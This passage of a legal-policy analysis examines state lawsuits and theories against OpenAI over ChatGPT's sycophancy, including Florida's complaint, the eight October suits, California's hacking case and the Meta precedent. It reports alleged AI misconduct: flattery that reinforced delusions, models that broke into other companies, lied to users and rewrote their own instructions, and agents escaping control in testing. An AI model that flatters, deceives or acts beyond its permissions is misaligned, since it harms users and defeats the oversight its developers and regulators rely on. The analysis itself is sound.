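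Critics thought Conway had avoided the hard question. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind judges elsewhere.

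In September 2025, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states let stand most of California's law on "addictive" personalized social media feeds for minors. The ruling gives states some room to regulate features meant to hold people's attention. But it did not concern a chatbot's answers, and adults have a stronger claim than children to choose what they read.

Requiring a warning raises its own speech problem. Szóka and colleagues call the disclosures that the FTC wants a form of compelled speech. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, but OpenAI could dispute whether a warning about its chatbot's tendency to agree with users is uncontroversial.

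### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover information that the company helped create or develop.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. That argument would be difficult to make in Ruth's case, since no website or other user wrote the praise she received. Theinnovationattorney wrote after the June subpoena that courts had not yet decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated answers.

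The Section 230 defense also conflicts with the claim that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Other courts may disagree, and OpenAI can raise both defenses in the alternative. Neither defense helps much with a false statement in OpenAI's own advertising, which no third party provided.

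### Federal efforts to override state AI rules

President Trump ordered the FTC in December 2025 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The order gave the agency until March 11, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The FTC released its draft on July 1 on a 2–0 vote and accepted comments until July 31. It did not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

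The FTC argues that the federal ban on deception overrides a state law if complying with that law would require a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which it says pressures companies to change their models' answers for ideological reasons. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit over that law in April, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

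The draft faces two legal problems. First, the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, and the agency cannot give itself the power to do so with a policy statement, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, also noted in July that Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules and had rejected attempts to do so in 2025. Second, the FTC has few court decisions to rely on. TechFreedom (2026) found in March that none of the agency's consumer-protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits.

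A lawsuit over sycophancy would be hard to override in this way, because New York would be using a general law on business conduct and asking OpenAI to make ChatGPT more truthful, which is what the FTC says consumers expect. A state order that required ChatGPT to withhold accurate information, even for safety reasons, would be easier to override.

The federal position could still matter in New York, because Section 349 gives a company a complete defense if its conduct is subject to and complies with the laws that the FTC administers, as the agency or the federal courts interpret them. The FTC's opinion would have less weight in a state without this defense. If the FTC adopts its lenient approach to technical errors, OpenAI could argue that unintended sycophancy complied with federal law. James could reasonably reply that an error that deceives no one can still be an unfair practice.

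### The theory with the fewest contested steps

A state's easiest case would be a deception claim over a specific, false statement by OpenAI about how it trains, tests or measures ChatGPT. The state would not have to define sycophancy, show that a particular reply caused an injury, or persuade a court that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's answers. Section 230 would be nearly irrelevant, and New York could bring such a claim over statements made before 2026.

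| Theory | Must the state prove actual or likely injury? | Does it depend on ChatGPT's answers? | Can New York use section 349 for April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by a specific false statement | No | Only if the statement describes them | Yes |
| Deception by omission | No | Usually | Yes |
| Unfairness | Yes | Usually | Probably not |
| Abusive conduct | No | Usually | Probably not |
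| Failure to warn | Yes, actual injury | Yes | Only as a deceptive omission |

OpenAI might still argue in its defense that a blog post about its principles is part of a public debate and not advertising. California's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that Nike's public statements about factory conditions could count as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

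A claim like this would also do little for Ruth, because it would penalize OpenAI only for misdescribing its product. A company that promised less could offer the same flattering chatbot without making a false statement. No public document has yet shown that any specific statement by OpenAI about ChatGPT's training or goals was false. If the subpoenaed records don't either, the states would have to rely more on unfairness claims, which would require them to prove likely harm and defend a case about what ChatGPT told its users.

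## What the state lawsuits allege about sycophancy and engagement

At least ten states sued OpenAI in 2026: Florida on June 1, eight others on October 14, and California in November. Florida's lawyers argue in detail that OpenAI profits from flattery, but most of their legal claims are based on other conduct. The states that sued in October allege that ChatGPT's agreeable manner is one of several causes of harm. California's case is about hacking.

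### How Florida says OpenAI profits from agreement

Florida sued in a state court in Highlands County 11 days before New York served its subpoena. The defendants include five OpenAI companies and Altman, whom the state wants to hold personally liable.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. It alleges that the feature made ChatGPT echo users' opinions and avoid telling them no, and that OpenAI designed it to draw people into ever deeper conversations, whether or not the answers were true or safe. According to the complaint, longer conversations benefit OpenAI by giving it more training data, leading more users to buy subscriptions and raising its market value.

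The subscription claim is the most concrete. Free access is limited, so someone absorbed in a long conversation may pay to continue. Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school and began musing about mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot compared his ideas to those of advanced thinkers in physics and suggested applying them to the knapsack problem, a hard puzzle about choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. When ChatGPT told him he needed the paid version to develop his theory fully, he upgraded immediately. It then assured him that he had broken modern encryption and should alert government agencies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent.

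Brooks's upgrade shows how flattery could sell a subscription, but one sale is weak evidence of a business strategy. Florida cites no comparison of upgrade rates between users given a flattering version and users given a candid one. In a hypothetical test, OpenAI gives a candid version to 200,000 free users and a flattering version to another 200,000. If 2.0 percent of the first group and 2.2 percent of the second upgrade within a month, the flattering version has brought in 400 extra subscriptions, too many to attribute to chance.

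The other two benefits are vaguer. ChatGPT's default settings let OpenAI train on users' conversations, but a transcript in which the chatbot convinces a man that he has broken encryption is of doubtful value for training a better chatbot. Almost anything that made ChatGPT more popular would raise the company's market value. Florida does not mention the ads that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February, which give the company a more direct reason to want people to use it often.

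Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone can't show sycophancy, because "yes" is often the right answer. An investigator would need to know how often ChatGPT agreed with something false or unwise.

Florida calls the design "purposeful", but its evidence comes from news stories, published studies, OpenAI's public statements and other people's lawsuits. The complaint quotes OpenAI's short first post about the April 2025 update but does not cite the fuller May 2 post, which described the thumbs-up signal and the A/B tests. It also does not cite the New York Times report that users of the sycophantic version were more likely to come back daily. These are the best public sources for a link between sycophancy and retention, and Florida could still add them by amending the complaint.

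The states also read too much into the OpenAI post they quote. In it, OpenAI admitted that its April update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous", but Florida applies those words to GPT-4o in general and names Adam Raine among the people it says the model devastated. Raine died before that update, so the state would need other evidence that the version he used was sycophantic.

### Which of Florida's claims depend on sycophancy

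The words "sycophancy" and "sycophantic" appear in only four of the 309 numbered paragraphs in Florida's complaint, and in none of its ten counts, the separate legal claims on which the court would rule. A Miami Herald story carried by ArcaMax said the complaint returns to sycophancy repeatedly, which is fair if one includes 11 consecutive paragraphs on the related subjects of delusions and prolonged conversations. By comparison, 31 paragraphs cover Altman's career and management.

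Each count incorporates all the facts alleged earlier, so the state can still argue that sycophancy supports any of the counts, though that argument is easier to make for some than for others.

| Florida's claim | Its connection to sycophancy or engagement |
|---|---|
| Unfair practices; unconscionable practices | Features that promote compulsive, prolonged use; false appearance of human emotions and characteristics, to gain trust and further engagement |
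| Deceptive practices | Human-like language as a false representation; no claim about what OpenAI measures or rewards |
| Unfair collection of children's data | None directly |
| Negligence; gross negligence | Unsafe design and inadequate testing in general |
| Defective design | OpenAI could have left out the harmful features |
| Failure to warn | No warning about addiction, self-harm, violence or mental decline |
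| Fraud | False assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | Relies on the conduct in the other counts |

Sycophancy could matter most to the defective-design claim. Florida argues separately that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. OpenAI's own figures would support the last argument, since GPT-5 scored much lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. But they would also help OpenAI dispute that the problem continues. Florida specifically connects five people with GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users lost access to in February, months before the state sued. Florida can seek penalties for past conduct, but it will probably need evidence about newer models to get an order governing OpenAI's future conduct.

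Florida's deception claim disputes OpenAI's statements about safety, testing and the ability to handle complex tasks. It does not dispute OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, though challenging that statement could be the state's easiest argument. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, which it says falsely represents the chatbot as having human characteristics. That argument is harder to make for adults who know they are using a chatbot, and Florida acknowledges that some users do.

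Many of the most serious examples in Florida's complaint have little to do with flattery. Before the Florida State University shooting, ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman how his pistol worked and when the student union was busiest. A blunt chatbot could have given the same answers. In another example, ChatGPT insulted a man who later died by suicide. That could still be sycophancy if he had asked for the insults, but Florida does not explain the exchange.

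Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, damages (including treble and punitive damages), and a permanent ban on the practices it considers illegal. Its most detailed request would require OpenAI to notify parents and get their consent for data from children under 13. The state does not ask the court to limit how OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings or return rates. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, doesn't use the word "sycophancy", but it quotes a state law enforcement official who warned parents about "a machine programmed to please".

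### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix noted large identical passages in the complaints. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans, according to a Platformer story reposted as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

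According to the story, the suing states all argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and then abused that trust. They allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan attacks.

The link to sycophancy is much stronger for some of these harms than for others. When ChatGPT agrees with a man who believes his mother is spying on him, the agreement itself harms him. With medical advice, flattery may explain why someone believed a wrong answer, but people also believe wrong answers from a chatbot that sounds neutral and knowledgeable. Someone who asks for help with an attack already wants to carry it out, so the states' better complaint is that ChatGPT complied with the request.

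The states' claims, brought under their consumer-protection laws, center on deception about safety. According to Nagle (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety*, the states accuse OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's risks to public safety. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), reports that the states also allege OpenAI led people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately while it put profit ahead of safety.

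Sycophancy could be useful evidence for that claim. OpenAI has admitted that its April 2025 release checks did not test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk. The states would still need to identify a statement that was misleading because of this gap. A general promise to take safety seriously would help them less than a claim to have tested for the ways ChatGPT might harm its users.

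The states differ mainly in emphasis. Arizona comes closest to alleging dependence. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If the transcripts show this happening often, they could support a claim that ChatGPT made it harder for users to stop using it, even when it didn't flatter them. Still, the headline of the Arizona Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, puts deception about safety first.

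*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, false medical advice, and replies that encourage violence or self-harm. The petition cites lawsuits by parents, including one over a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him a combination of drugs was safe. Attorney General Brenna Bird called the chatbot a "fake friend" and accused OpenAI of using children as "lab rats" in a race for, among other things, the most users.

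Bird also quoted Altman telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Altman was talking about the technology as a whole, and the remark doesn't show that OpenAI chose a flattering version of ChatGPT despite knowing the risk. A state could still use it to argue that OpenAI knowingly accepts harm.

Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The design code deals with how companies build online services that children use. It would not protect adults from sycophancy, but it gives Nebraska a more direct way to challenge features that prolong use than a general ban on deception does.

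Kansas, Montana and West Virginia make the same core accusations about harm to children and misleading claims of safety. Idaho's lawyers stress deaths and cyberattacks, and allege "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The pause would address the risk of models breaking into other systems during testing, but not flattery in models OpenAI has already released.

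The hacking allegations make these suits much broader than a case about ChatGPT's manner. *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) describes claims ranging from the chatbot's design to the company's recent trouble with rogue agents. The states allege that OpenAI's models broke into other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. A state could win on those claims without proving anything about sycophancy.

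### California's case is about hacking

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. In his office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accused OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) described the suit the same way.

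The introduction to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety, but the introduction contains nothing about sycophancy or keeping ChatGPT's users engaged.

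California's experience with its own subpoenas is more relevant to New York. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced one of them in late September, and the state sued less than two months later. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

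If OpenAI treated New York the same way, the state would lack the A/B test results and launch discussions it would need to judge whether OpenAI knowingly chose flattery. But California's account comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and a company may resist handing over details of security failures more than old test results for a retired chatbot. OpenAI had said in June that it was cooperating with the New York-led investigation.

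### OpenAI's defense and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing parental controls, break reminders and versions of its models with safeguards suited to a user's age. It called its protections for young people "industry-leading". Two months earlier, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations.

The new product complicates the states' case because, according to the AP story, all the incidents and findings in the October complaints may predate its release. The states replied that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, supported that doubt earlier in October when it found that some of the protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product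 for teenagers.

Florida had different complaints about the older parental controls. It alleged that they worked only if a parent and child linked their accounts, and that even then OpenAI alerted parents only in limited situations. It also alleged that parents could not find out what their child had told ChatGPT. These complaints predate ChatGPT for Teens, and some may not apply to it.

Even a perfect product for teenagers would not address much of the case about sycophancy, because Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg, the
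man in the Connecticut case, were both adults. Break reminders also do little to reduce flattery. The reduction in sycophancy that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 is a better answer, but OpenAI did not mention it in the statement Platformer quoted.

OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". Kran et al. and Cheng et al. both found that sycophancy is common across companies' models, so rules for OpenAI alone would solve only part of the problem. But a company that misleads its customers isn't excused because its competitors have the same fault.

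### The Meta cases as a model

State attorneys general have investigated a technology company's engagement techniques before. In November 2021, a group of them announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people, including the techniques Meta used to get them to use it more often and for longer. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court and others sued separately, for a total of 42 attorneys general.

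They alleged that Meta had designed features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and visible like counts to keep children on its platforms despite knowing the harm. They also accused the company of misleading the public about safety. Their complaint drew on Meta's internal documents, many of which the public could at first see only in redacted form.

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Section 230 blocked part of the states' unfairness case against Meta but let much of the litigation continue. In August 2026, Meta settled during a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and agreed to add stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. The AP puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, puts it at $16.7 billion. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement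 may have made the states more eager to bring cases against large technology companies.

New Mexico sued Meta separately in its own courts in December 2023, after investigators had posed as children online. It accused the company of exposing minors to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about safety, and it won a verdict. According to the summary of *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the states' consumer-protection strategy won $942 million from Meta. That is about 5 percent of the August settlement, so the figure probably refers to New Mexico's case. The October plaintiffs have followed New Mexico's example by filing in eight state courts, where a loss before one judge would not bind the other seven.

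Judging by the Meta timetable, the New York-led coalition may still be at an early stage. The states sued Meta 23 months after announcing their investigation and settled nearly three years later. At the same pace, the coalition would sue OpenAI in about May 2028 and settle in early 2031. It could move faster, because state lawyers now have experience from the Meta cases and OpenAI has already published an account of how one sycophantic update happened.

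The comparison with Meta has limits, mainly because ChatGPT writes its own answers. Users write most of what appears on Instagram, so the states had to separate Instagram's design from users' posts to get around Section 230. That law protects OpenAI less, but the company has a stronger free-speech argument when the states challenge the wording of an answer.

Sycophancy is also harder to remove than a feature such as autoplay. Meta can turn off nighttime notifications for every teenager and prove that it has. OpenAI has no such switch for sycophancy, which can appear as praise at the start of an answer or as a risk the answer leaves out. A settlement would therefore have to specify tests and acceptable scores, and experts still disagree on what those tests should measure.

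In another respect, a chatbot case could be easier to prove. Someone who spends hours on Instagram sees thousands of posts, and lawyers may struggle to show which ones contributed to an illness. A ChatGPT log records both sides of a conversation in order, so a court can see whether the chatbot introduced a delusion, agreed with one or tried to correct it.

### How the suits relate to the New York-led investigation

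Florida sued before New York served the subpoena, so any documents produced in response cannot have shaped the original complaint. If they belonged to the coalition, the October plaintiffs had four months in which they could have seen some of OpenAI's records, but no published source shows that they did. The reported evidence in Iowa's petition includes other people's lawsuits, which its lawyers could have found without a subpoena. California relied on its own subpoenas in a separate investigation.

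The states that sued can also seek evidence about sycophancy through their lawsuits. If OpenAI fails to get a case dismissed early on, the state can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath. A judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over. Iowa or Nebraska could therefore obtain the internal discussions of the April 2025 launch before the New York coalition decides whether to sue.

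No court appears to have ruled on the substance of the claims in any of these suits by early December. The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC's 2025 orders on AI companions were for a general study, but the new subpoenas are part of an investigation that could lead to enforcement. They reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Sycophancy is not named among the reported subjects, but records about safeguards could include tests for it.
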